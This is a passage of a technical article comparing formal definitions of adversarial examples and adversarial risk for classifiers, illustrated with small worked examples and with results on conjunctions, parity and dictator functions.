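# Formal definitions of adversarial examples and the true labels they assume

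## What a definition of adversarial examples has to specify

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then labelled it a gibbon.

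Most researchers would accept that description, but it is too imprecise to use in a proof. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found no consistent definition in the literature (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018), and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues regretted that some authors use the same term for different notions (*On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, 2019). Much of the difficulty comes from the word "wrong". A label is wrong relative to some right answer, and when an algorithm has produced a new image, it is not obvious what determines the right answer. Several well-known theorems conclude that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces, but what each one establishes depends on the definition it uses.

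### Notation

A classifier is a function h that gives every input one label from a fixed list. A training algorithm produces h from labeled inputs. An image classifier's input is a list of pixel brightness values, so the panda photograph is a single point x in a space with one dimension for each value. The classifier labels every point in that space, including the points that look like television static, which are most of them.

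The inputs that a classifier meets in use are more special, and theorists model them as random draws from a probability distribution D. They also posit a true labelling function c, sometimes called the oracle, which gives every input its correct label. For the panda photograph, c(x) = panda. In image tasks human judgement usually plays this role: Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, assume that each input has exactly one true label, which might reflect "a human's classification of an image". Ordinary error is then

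Pr [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ], with x drawn from D.

The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and ordinary error is the probability that a random input falls in it. This probability can be estimated by holding some labelled photographs back from training and counting the mistakes h makes on them. The estimate requires the value of c only on photographs that people have already labelled, whereas altered photographs don't yet have labels.

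Calling an alteration slight requires a measure of distance between inputs. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number in the list. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For strings of zeros and ones, theorists use the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions that differ. The largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, ε, and the ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. For the panda, the budget was .007 in the maximum norm, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image encoding can record. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that a standard PNG file could not store the change.

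Adversarial risk, the counterpart of ordinary error, has the form

Pr [ some x′ in the ball around x has h(x′) ≠ ___ ], with x drawn from D.

The blank is where definitions differ most.

### The first descriptions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a test image x, picked a label l that the network h had not given it, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that h(x + r) = l, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of pictures "ostrich" after it had labelled the originals correctly. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

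Their formula contains h and l but not c. The ostrich answer counts as an error because they assume, in prose, that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". (Later in the same paper, they say more cautiously that tiny perturbations do not "normally" change the class.) The assumption is surely right for their pictures, but it depends on a person looking at them. "Imperceptible" means that a viewer doesn't notice the change, and "misclassified" relies on the same viewer, who would still call the picture a bus.

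One comparison by Szegedy and colleagues shows how easy it is to define the correct label without considering what a viewer would see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still scored 51%. Computing that score requires a correct label for each noisy image, and Szegedy and colleagues used the label of the original clean digit. This convention is reasonable, but it is a different standard from the answer a person would give when shown the noisy image.

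Goodfellow and colleagues made the search much cheaper. Training adjusts a network to reduce a cost J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the label attached to x. Their method computes how J changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the cost:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

A linear classifier shows why such a small step can change the output so much. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, the step shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

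*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a reason, independent of any viewer, why the altered panda image keeps its label. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so where the classes are well separated, a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. This reason does not cover the paper's MNIST experiments, where ε was .25, a quarter of the way from black to white, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The paper justifies the larger ε by observing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that human observers can read the altered digits without difficulty. This justification relies on human judgment, but only to approve ε as a whole, not to label each altered image. When the paper turns to training networks on altered images, it notes that a rule that "copies labels from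 nearby points" replaces the human labeller.

### How far x′ may lie from x

A norm budget is a rough stand-in for either of two different conditions, that a person would not notice the change or that a person would still give the same answer. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change in any of the standard norms, while images at the same Euclidean distance from an original can look very different from one another. Budgets in different norms are also hard to compare. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.25 is a change of 0.25 in the maximum norm but 7 in the Euclidean norm. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, concede that a norm ball simplifies human perception and defend it only for sufficiently small ε.

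A definition of adversarial examples need not require the change to be imperceptible. Elsayed and colleagues call including that requirement a common misunderstanding. For example, when they altered pictures of cats so that networks would label them dogs, they changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice on a screen. They required only that a person with unlimited time would still name the same object.

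Some attackers don't have to stay within a norm budget. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will accept any change that leaves the fight watchable. A spammer who composes an advertisement as an image has no original to stay close to. Without an original x, the blank in the formula for adversarial risk can only hold the true label of the finished image, since there is no earlier answer from the classifier and no true label of an original.

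*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of adversarial examples that uses no norm but still compares the altered image x′ with an original x. Most annotators must give x and x′ the same label, the classifier must give x′ a different one, and people's average rating of how manipulated the images look may differ between altered and original images by at most a set tolerance. The last condition makes imperceptibility an empirical claim, which the study tested with 346 participants on six published attacks, three that recolour images and three that use image-generating models. None of the six produced imperceptible images.

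Most definitions also put a condition on the starting input x. If h already mislabels x, an attacker could return x unchanged and claim success, so Szegedy and colleagues, and later Fazlija and colleagues, start from inputs that h classifies correctly.

### Existence and search

The formula for adversarial risk requires only that a suitable x′ exists somewhere in the ball, but an attacker also has to find it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) state in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that, under their own definitions, finding x′ may be computationally infeasible even when it exists.

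Szegedy and colleagues treated the exact search as too hard and instead used a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the network's loss on the target label. Marro and Lombardi later studied the exact problem for ReLU networks, a common type built from sums, multiplications by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether the ball around x contains any input on which the network changes its answer is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can settle every case unless P = NP. Proving that the ball contains no such input is coNP-complete.

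Those are worst-case results, and adversarial examples seem much easier to find in typical networks. When Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven approximate attacks on small image networks, the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer by only 2% to 5% on average. For convolutional networks with random weights, a type of network common in image recognition when trained, an earlier proof had shown that adversarial examples exist but gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that, under mild conditions, a single gradient step reaches one with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of the step is about the length of the input divided by the square root of the input's dimension, which is close to the smallest possible.

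Still, adversarial examples can exist even when no efficient attacker can find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define robustness as a game in which a challenger trains h and draws an input x, the attacker may query h, and the attacker wins by returning a nearby x′ that h gets wrong. They then build a task on which the winner depends on the attacker's computing power. They start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and attach to each input a short digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it is invalid, the classifier reports tampering, and if it is valid, the classifier answers as before. An attacker who changes x into x′ now needs a valid signature for x′, and no efficient algorithm can produce one if standard cryptographic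 assumptions hold. An attacker with unlimited time can try every signature, and because signatures are short, the forged input still lies close to the original. The full construction also has to stop the attacker from swapping the key that verifies the signature. Nobody has shown that image recognition behaves like this, and Garg and colleagues leave that question open.

The distinction also affects how to read experimental results. Researchers usually report how often a particular search fails to find an adversarial example. This can overstate a classifier's robustness but never understate it, because a search can get stuck and miss adversarial examples that are in the ball. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. The theorems about inevitability concern whether adversarial examples exist, and do not by themselves give an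 attacker a way to find them.

### What h(x′) is compared with

Diochnos and colleagues set out three labels that h(x′), the classifier's answer on the altered input, can be required to differ from: h(x), its answer on the original; c(x), the true label of the original; and c(x′), the true label of the altered input. Authors often switch between them without saying so. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) introduces adversarial examples as inputs that lead to an incorrect prediction, but then gives the condition h(x′) ≠ h(x), which any change of answer satisfies, including a change from a wrong label to the right one. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) defines the "ground truth label" as h(x), so the classifier cannot be wrong about the original. Daniely and Mehalel study networks with random weights and no task, so there is no true label and a definition can only require that the answer change.

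Other definitions include the viewer explicitly. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) treats the human annotator as a second classifier with its own distance. But people's answers are not always correct. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the correct answer is a fact of arithmetic and people in a hurry often get it wrong. They wanted to find out whether altered images also mislead people who see them for less than a tenth of a second, and a definition that treated human answers as correct would have ruled the question out. They found "mistake" much harder to define for pictures, because an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene that could determine the correct label. They instead used the label that people had given the clean image, and assumed that the change was too small to alter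 the true class.

Even that fallback is unreliable for language models because, as *Position* (2025) argues, a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task for an attacker to make it fail at. The problem is narrower for an ordinary classifier, whose task is clear enough. A definition has to specify which answer h(x′) must match, and who or what supplies that answer when nobody has labelled x′.

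## Three definitions and when they agree

Diochnos and colleagues define an adversarial risk for each of the three possible standards for h(x′). In all three formulas, x is a random draw from D, and x′ can be any input in the ball around x, including x itself.

Prediction-change risk = Pr [ some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]

Corrupted-instance risk = Pr [ some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]

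Error-region risk = Pr [ some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

Prediction-change risk is the probability that a small enough change to the input can flip the prediction of the classifier h. It depends on h and the inputs it receives, but not on any true label. As Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, a flip counts even if the new prediction is correct for the changed input x′.

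Corrupted-instance risk treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier has to recover the label of x. Suppose a scanner smudges a handwritten 7 until it looks like a 1. If a mail-sorting machine then reads a 1, it has labelled the smudged image as any person would, but the letter goes to the wrong address. The corrupted-instance condition counts this as a failure because the original digit was a 7.

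Error-region risk is the probability that the attacker can reach an input that h gets wrong. Of the three conditions, only this one guarantees that h is wrong about the input it received, so Diochnos and colleagues use it by default.

Gourdeau and colleagues call the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball", since it is zero only if h equals c exactly throughout the ball around every input that D produces. They call the corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball", since it is zero only if h keeps the constant label c(x) throughout that ball. In their reading, the exact version measures how faithful h is to the truth, and the constant version measures how sensitive h is to corrupted inputs.

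The three risks also require different numbers of true labels. Prediction-change risk requires none, and corrupted-instance risk requires one for each original input, which test sets already supply. Error-region risk requires one for every input in every ball. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of a single MNIST image at more than 10²⁰⁰. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say that the error-region condition typically cannot be measured and use the corrupted-instance condition instead.

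Most of the papers that Gourdeau (2023) reviews in the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* also use this definition, and it remains a standard choice. Both *SDM* (2026) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) require the answer on x′ to differ from the correct label of x. Gourdeau also notes that the formula still works, with y in place of c(x), when no function c exists and each x comes with a label y that may be partly random.

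### When the three risks are equal

Diochnos and colleagues give two assumptions under which the definitions agree. The first, initial correctness, is that h(x) = c(x) for every x that D can produce. The second, truth proximity, is that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball around such an x, which means no change within the budget alters the true label.

The proof is short. Take any x that D can produce and any x′ in its ball. Then

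h(x) = c(x) = c(x′),

where initial correctness gives the first equality and truth proximity gives the second. The three definitions compare h(x′) with h(x), c(x) and c(x′), and these are now the same label. So x′ meets all three conditions or none of them. Since this holds for every x′ in the ball, x has an adversarial example under one definition exactly when it has one under the others, and the three probabilities are equal. Nothing in the argument depends on the number of labels or on how one measures distance.

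Each assumption supports one of the two equalities. Without initial correctness, h(x) can differ from c(x), so prediction-change risk can differ from the other two risks. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk remain equal because c(x) and c(x′) are still the same label. Without truth proximity, c(x′) can differ from c(x), so error-region risk can differ from the other two, which remain equal. If both assumptions fail, all three risks can be different.

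It is also possible to bound how far apart they get. Consider an x that h already mislabels. The attacker can leave it alone, because x′ = x satisfies h(x′) ≠ c(x), so corrupted-instance risk includes every such x. Prediction-change risk includes it only if h changes its answer somewhere in the ball. On an x that h labels correctly, the two conditions are identical. It follows that

corrupted-instance risk − prediction-change risk = Pr [ h mislabels x and gives the same answer throughout the ball ].

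The difference is never negative and never larger than the ordinary error.

Error-region and corrupted-instance risk can differ on an input x only if the true label changes somewhere in the ball around x, so the gap between them is at most the probability of drawing such an x. Either risk can be the larger, and Gourdeau and colleagues call the two incomparable in general.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because good classifiers are usually right on the original input and small changes almost never alter the true label. By the first bound, prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk differ by at most five percentage points for a classifier with 95% accuracy. That difference is negligible when an attack succeeds on almost every image, but it could matter when comparing two defences that score within a few points of each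 other. An ordinary labelled test set is enough to estimate the first bound. The second depends on how often the true label changes inside a ball, which such a test set does not measure.

### Ten inputs on a line

A small example shows that all three risks can differ. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the budget is 1, so an attacker can change an input by at most 1. The true label c is 0 for inputs 1 to 5 and 1 for inputs 6 to 10. The classifier h outputs 0 for inputs 1 to 7 and 1 for inputs 8 to 10, so its error region is {6, 7} and its ordinary error is 0.2.

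| Input x | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label c(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier's label h(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction-change example within one step | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Corrupted-instance example within one step | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Error-region example within one step | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

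The prediction-change risk is 0.2, because h changes its answer only between 7 and 8. The corrupted-instance risk is 0.3, because it also includes input 6, which h already gets wrong. An attacker can't change h's answer on 6, since h answers 0 on 5, 6 and 7.

The error-region risk is 0.4, and the extra input is 5. Moving 5 to 6 changes the true label from 0 to 1, but h still outputs 0. This output is wrong for 6, but it matches both h's output on 5 and the true label of 5, so neither of the other two definitions counts 6 as an adversarial example. Here h is too insensitive, whereas the usual complaint about image networks is that they are too sensitive.

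Both assumptions fail here. Initial correctness fails at 6 and 7. Truth proximity fails at 5 and 6, because each is one step from an input with the other true label.

Truth proximity holds again if we change D so that it never produces 5 or 6 and makes the other eight inputs equally likely. The attacker can still move an input onto 5 or 6. But the ball around 4 is {3, 4, 5}, where the true label is always 0, and the ball around 7 is {6, 7, 8}, where it is always 1, so no allowed change can alter the true label of an input that D produces.

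Now take a classifier h that answers 1 on inputs of 7 or more. It is right on all eight inputs, so it would get a perfect score on any test set drawn from D. Its only mistake is at 6, which D never produces but an attacker can reach from 7. Moving 7 to 6 changes h's answer from 1 to 0, while the true label is 1 at both. All three definitions therefore count only input 7, and all three risks are 1/8.

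This is a small version of the usual picture of adversarial examples, in which a network does well on natural photographs and fails on slightly altered ones. It also shows that initial correctness is a weaker assumption than it may seem, because it requires h to be right only on the inputs that D produces, and h can still be wrong on inputs that only an attacker would construct. If h equalled c on every possible input, the error region would be empty, and no adversarial examples would exist under the error-region definition.

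### Perfect and useless classifiers

We can now compare the definitions on two extreme classifiers, with D again covering all ten inputs. One classifier is perfect (h = c everywhere), and the other outputs 0 for every input.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 from 8 up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Perfect (h = c) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
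| Always answers 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The perfect classifier never makes a mistake, but its prediction-change risk and corrupted-instance risk are both 0.2. This is because inputs 5 and 6 are neighbours with different true labels, so a classifier that labels both correctly has to change its answer between them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that the two risks are equal for any perfect classifier. Both then measure how often D produces an input close to a point where the true label changes. That is a property of the task, so it would be wrong to report it as a vulnerability of h.

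Whether the corrupted-instance verdict is unfair depends on the task. It seems right for the mail-sorting machine, because a machine that correctly reads the smudged digit as a 1 still sends the letter to the wrong place, and the customer has reason to complain. On that reading of the task, c is not a perfect classifier, because it gives the label of the digit that arrives, while the customer wants the label of the digit that was sent. If the task is to name what is in the picture, the verdict is wrong.

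The classifier that always answers 0 has a prediction-change risk of zero at any budget and on any task, because its answer never changes. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier robustness measure based on changes of prediction, which a trivial network could satisfy by always giving the same incorrect answer. The other two risks, 0.5 and 0.6 in this example, do reflect the classifier's errors because they are always at least as large as the ordinary error.

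Prediction-change risk is still useful alongside a measure of accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the corrupted-instance risk of a two-label classifier into two parts:

corrupted-instance risk = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that h labels x correctly but changes its answer somewhere within the budget. For the three classifiers in the table, the sums are 0.2 + 0.1, 0 + 0.2 and 0.5 + 0. Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this split. Its objective has two parts, balanced by an adjustable weight. The first part penalises wrong answers on the original inputs. The second penalises differences between the network's outputs on x and x′, and doesn't use a true label. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks and defences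 that had roughly 2,000 submissions.

In an example from the same paper, a perfect classifier has a higher corrupted-instance risk than a useless one. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between −1 and +1. Every input is within ε of a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no ordinary error but a corrupted-instance risk of 1. For a classifier that always answers +1, both values are 1/2.

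On the strips, prediction-change risk is 1 for the perfect classifier and 0 for the constant one, and error-region risk is the reverse. Zhang and colleagues use the example to illustrate a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Under the error-region definition there is no trade-off, since the accurate classifier is also the robust one.

The strips are an extreme case, but a large enough budget has the same effect on the ten inputs. At a budget of 2, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.4, still below the constant classifier's 0.5. At a budget of 3 its risk is 0.6, because inputs 3 to 8 can all cross the true boundary, and the constant classifier now looks better. Gourdeau describes the limit of this process. When the ball covers the whole space, a constant function has the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk, whereas the true labelling function always has the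 lowest error-region risk. (For some simple functions of bits, a constant already beats the truth at a budget of one bit.)

Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness, the average distance from x to the nearest x′ that meets the condition. It needs no budget, and higher values are better. On the ten inputs, the classifier that switches at 8 has an average distance of 3.4 steps under the prediction-change definition, 3.1 under the corrupted-instance definition and 2.1 under the error-region definition. For the perfect classifier the figures are 3, 3 and infinity, the last because it makes no errors. For the constant classifier they are infinity, infinity and 1.5. Its corrupted-instance figure is infinite because it always answers 0, so no change to an input whose true label is 0 can make it answer wrongly. Even the corrupted-instance definition therefore makes this useless classifier look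 perfectly robust, although its risk under that definition is 0.5.

Experimenters can still use prediction-change or corrupted-instance risk. Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of a risk from the method of estimating it, and they accept that these two risks may serve as approximations of error-region risk when c(x′) is unknown. Comparing h(x′) with the original instance's label may be the only practical way to estimate error-region risk, but the estimate is only as reliable as the truth proximity assumption.

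### Requiring a mistake about both inputs

A hybrid definition avoids the wrong verdicts on both extreme classifiers. It requires one x′ in the ball to satisfy two conditions at once:

h(x′) ≠ c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Diochnos and colleagues call the resulting risk "strong" and trace it to Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018). *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, the 2018 paper, also subtracts the ordinary error in its version. For an altered input to count as an adversarial example, the classifier's label for it must now be wrong for both that input and the original.

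On the ten inputs at a budget of 1, the hybrid risk is 0.3 for the classifier that switches at 8, 0 for the perfect classifier, and 0.5 for the constant one. The perfect classifier's risk is 0 because h(x′) ≠ c(x′) never holds. Being constant does not lower the constant classifier's risk, because both conditions hold when the attacker leaves any of the five inputs it mislabels unchanged.

The hybrid risk is never larger than the corrupted-instance risk or the error-region risk, since each of those imposes only one of its two conditions. Unlike the error-region risk, it does not count input 5, because the classifier's answer of 0 at input 6 is wrong for 6 but right for 5. With only two labels, an answer can differ from both c(x) and c(x′) only if those two are equal, so the hybrid counts exactly the errors that an attacker can reach without changing the true label. With three or more labels,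 it can also count errors where the true label changes. For example, a change could turn a cat into a dog while h answers "truck", which is wrong for both animals.

Whether to drop input 5 depends on what the word "adversarial" is meant to cover. If an adversarial example should be a change that should not have mattered, the hybrid is right to leave input 5 out. If the concern is that an attacker can make h give a false answer, moving 5 to 6 does that, and leaving input 5 out understates the danger. Diochnos and colleagues do not pursue the hybrid further and concentrate on the three basic definitions.

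### Which of two neighbours is adversarial

Mu and Lim adopt a definition that they describe as often the most intuitive and widely accepted. An input x′ near x is an adversarial example of x if h labels x correctly and h(x′) differs from the label of x. This is the corrupted-instance condition with the added requirement that h label x correctly.

They then consider a case where h mislabels the original but correctly labels one of its neighbours, and ask whether the original should count as the adversarial input relative to that neighbour. They acknowledge the ambiguity and keep the definition, which they do not consider flawed.

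Inputs 7 and 8 are such a pair for the classifier that switches at 8. Both have the true label 1, but h is wrong on 7 and right on 8. If D produces 8, then 7 is an adversarial example by Mu and Lim's definition. If D produces 7, there is no adversarial example under that definition, because h was already wrong. The same wrong answer on 7 is therefore an adversarial example or an ordinary mistake depending on which of the two inputs D produced.

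Under this requirement, only input 8 has an adversarial example for h, so the probability of drawing an input that has one is 0.1. It is 0.2 for the perfect classifier and 0 for the constant one, so the results are wrong at both extremes. Mu and Lim's measure of adversarial robustness avoids the misleading 0 for the constant classifier, because it is the probability that h is right on x and keeps giving the right label of x throughout the ball. This equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk, which is 0.7 for h, 0.8 for the perfect classifier and 0.5 for the constant one. An original input that h mislabels has no adversarial example on this account but still lowers h's robustness.

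The three basic definitions resolve the puzzle in different ways. The prediction-change definition is symmetric, so when h(7) differs from h(8), each input is an adversarial example of the other, even though h labels 8 correctly. The corrupted-instance definition does better on this pair. It counts only 7 as adversarial, because h's answer on 7 is wrong for 8 while its answer on 8 is right for 7. But with the perfect classifier, it still makes inputs 5 and 6 adversarial examples of each other, even though the classifier labels both correctly.

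Under the error-region definition, 7 is an error and 8 is not, wherever the attacker started. The original x only determines whether the attacker can reach that point within the budget.

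## How far the definitions diverge, and what a learner must ask

In the ten-input example, the three definitions differ by a step or two. On strings of bits the gaps can be much larger, and one can still calculate them exactly for simple functions. In this section an input is a string of n bits, and the budget is the number of bits an attacker may flip. Every string is equally likely unless stated otherwise.

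### Monotone conjunctions

A monotone conjunction has a list of variables and outputs 1 if all of them equal 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, a rule that approves a loan exactly when the applicant passes checks 3, 7 and 12 is a monotone conjunction of three variables. "Monotone" means that no condition requires a variable to be 0. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions using monotone conjunctions for both the truth c and the classifier h. Here |c| and |h| are the lengths of their lists.

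A conjunction of many variables rarely outputs 1. A random string satisfies a conjunction of k variables with probability 2^(−k), so a conjunction of 20 variables outputs 1 on about one string in a million.

Under the prediction-change definition, robustness (here the average number of flips an attacker needs) equals

|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

In a random string, half of h's variables are 0 on average. If h outputs 0, the attacker must set all of those to 1 to change the output, which accounts for the first term. The tiny second term comes from the strings on which h outputs 1. None of h's variables are 0 in these strings, but changing the output still takes one flip.

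Under the corrupted-instance definition, robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2, so it also grows with the length of h's list. Under the error-region definition, unless h = c, robustness lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, so it grows with the length of the shorter list. The shorter list matters because the attacker only needs to make h and c disagree. Setting every variable on that list to 1 makes its function output 1, while the other function still outputs 0 if any of its remaining variables is 0.

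### The FIND-S experiment

FIND-S is a textbook algorithm for learning a conjunction. It starts with a list of all n variables. For each training example with label 1, it removes every variable that is 0 in that example, because c evidently does not require it. Examples with label 0 change nothing. The learned list therefore contains all of c's variables, possibly with extra ones, so h can err only by outputting 0 where the true label is 1.

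Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S on strings of 100 bits with 7,232 training examples. With probability at least 95%, that many examples guarantee an ordinary error of at most 1% under any distribution. They tried 30 target lengths and averaged over 500 runs for each. When the target c had at most eight variables, FIND-S always found it exactly. When c had between 20 and 99 variables, FIND-S almost always returned its starting list, because the training data contained no example with label 1. For a 20-variable target, the chance that any of the 7,232 examples has label 1 is about 0.7%.

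By the usual standard, the resulting rule is excellent. It requires all 100 bits to be 1, so it outputs 0 on every string except one, and it is wrong about once in a million inputs. Someone who tested it on 10,000 fresh random strings would have a 99% chance of seeing no mistake at all. The formulas give these values for it:

| | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|
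| Average number of flips needed | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Risk at a budget of 10 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.59 |
| Risk at a budget of 21 | 0.000000002 | 0.000001 | 1 |

With 21 flips an attacker can make this rule err from any starting point, yet its prediction-change risk is about two in a billion.

A random string has about ten zeros among the 20 variables that c uses. The attacker sets those to 1, which changes the true label from 0 to 1. The rule h still outputs 0, because about 40 of the other 80 bits are 0.

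Almost all of the apparent robustness in the figure of 50 is the distance to an input that h labels correctly. From a string whose true label is 0, the other two definitions require the attacker to make h output 1, and h does that only on the string of all ones, whose true label is 1.

The gap between the definitions depends on how the learner errs. Diochnos and colleagues also tested the Swapping Algorithm, a local search that adds, drops or exchanges variables and keeps at most eight in this setting. When the target has 20 or more variables, h therefore has fewer variables than the target, and all three definitions give about 4 flips. The FIND-S rule is thus more than 12 times as robust as the eight-variable rule under the prediction-change definition, but 2.5 times as robust under the error-region definition.

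### Parity functions

A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones at certain positions in the string is odd. Flipping the bit at any of those positions changes the output, so every string is one flip away from a string with the other label, and truth proximity fails everywhere.

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if h equals the true parity function, its risk under the corrupted-instance definition is 1 at any budget of at least one bit, whatever the distribution. A constant answer has a risk of only 1/2 on uniformly random strings, so it scores better than the true function, as it did on the alternating strips.

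Conjunctions show a smaller version of the same effect. At a budget of one, a true conjunction of k variables has a corrupted-instance risk of (k + 1)/2^k against itself, because the attacker can change its output on the strings that satisfy it and on those that miss by exactly one variable. The constant 0 is wrong only on the strings that satisfy the conjunction, so its risk is 1/2^k. With three variables, the true conjunction has risk 1/2 and the constant has risk 1/8. Gourdeau proves that the constant has the lower risk for every length.

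Under the error-region definition, a learner that returns a parity function must find c exactly. A parity function that uses the wrong positions has an error-region risk of 1 at a budget of one, because flipping a single position that only one of the two functions uses turns agreement into disagreement. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings, so any parity function with an ordinary error below one half is the true one. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, recovers it from random examples. Gourdeau extends the argument to a wider family of distributions. An ordinary learning algorithm therefore reaches an error-region risk of zero at every budget on this task, although the function it finds has the worst possible corrupted-instance risk.

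### The need for labels outside the sample

A drawback of the error-region definition is that its loss depends on the true label of every input in the ball, not just that of the training example. For 100-bit inputs and a budget of 10, each ball holds about 19 trillion strings, and the training data contain labels for almost none of them.

When inputs are lists of real numbers, even the corrupted-instance loss is hard to evaluate, because the ball contains infinitely many points and nobody can check h on all of them. Gourdeau and colleagues add that restricting the inputs to fractions would not make the error-region loss computable. A program could eventually find an error if one exists, but no program could confirm in every case that there is none.

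A learner might not need to compute this loss to make it small. FIND-S never estimates any adversarial risk, yet it reaches an error-region risk of zero when c has eight variables or fewer. The missing labels are a bigger problem when two candidate ground truths agree on every example the learner will ever see.

### Two dictators

A dictator function copies one bit of its input and ignores the rest. Gourdeau and colleagues use c₁, which copies the first bit, and c₂, which copies the second. They choose a distribution D under which the first two bits are always equal and the other bits are random. One of the two functions gives the true labels.

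Ordinary learning is trivial here because c₁ and c₂ give every example the same label. A learner can return either one and never make a mistake on an input from D.

Now let the attacker flip one bit. Take any x that D can produce and flip its first bit. On the altered string c₁ and c₂ disagree, so whatever h outputs there is wrong for one of them. Each x therefore counts towards h's error-region risk against c₁, or towards its risk against c₂, or both. Adding up over all x gives

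risk of h against c₁ + risk of h against c₂ ≥ 1.

At least one of the two risks is 1/2 or more. The learner's data would look the same whichever function is the truth, so the learner cannot distinguish them. If a coin toss decides which one is the truth, the expected risk is at least 1/2 for any number of examples and any amount of computation.

The corrupted-instance definition gives the same number for a different reason. Suppose the shared bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attacker can change a string that begins 11 or one that begins 00 into the same string beginning 01. The two originals have different labels, so any answer on the altered string is wrong for one of them, and no classifier has a corrupted-instance risk below 1/2. Under this definition the learner has all the information it needs but no robust classifier exists, whereas under the error-region definition a perfect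 classifier exists but the learner cannot identify it.

With a third copy of the bit, the two definitions give opposite results. If the first three bits are always equal, no single flip changes their majority vote, so the vote's corrupted-instance risk is 0. But if the truth is c₁, flipping the first bit changes the true label and leaves the vote unchanged, so the vote's error-region risk is 1.

The error-region definition is arguably too strict here, because if two bits always agree in the data, a string in which they differ may not describe anything real. Gourdeau concedes that it might be unfair to require a learning algorithm to do well on such strings, and turns to distributions that rule them out.

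### What a learner can achieve from random examples

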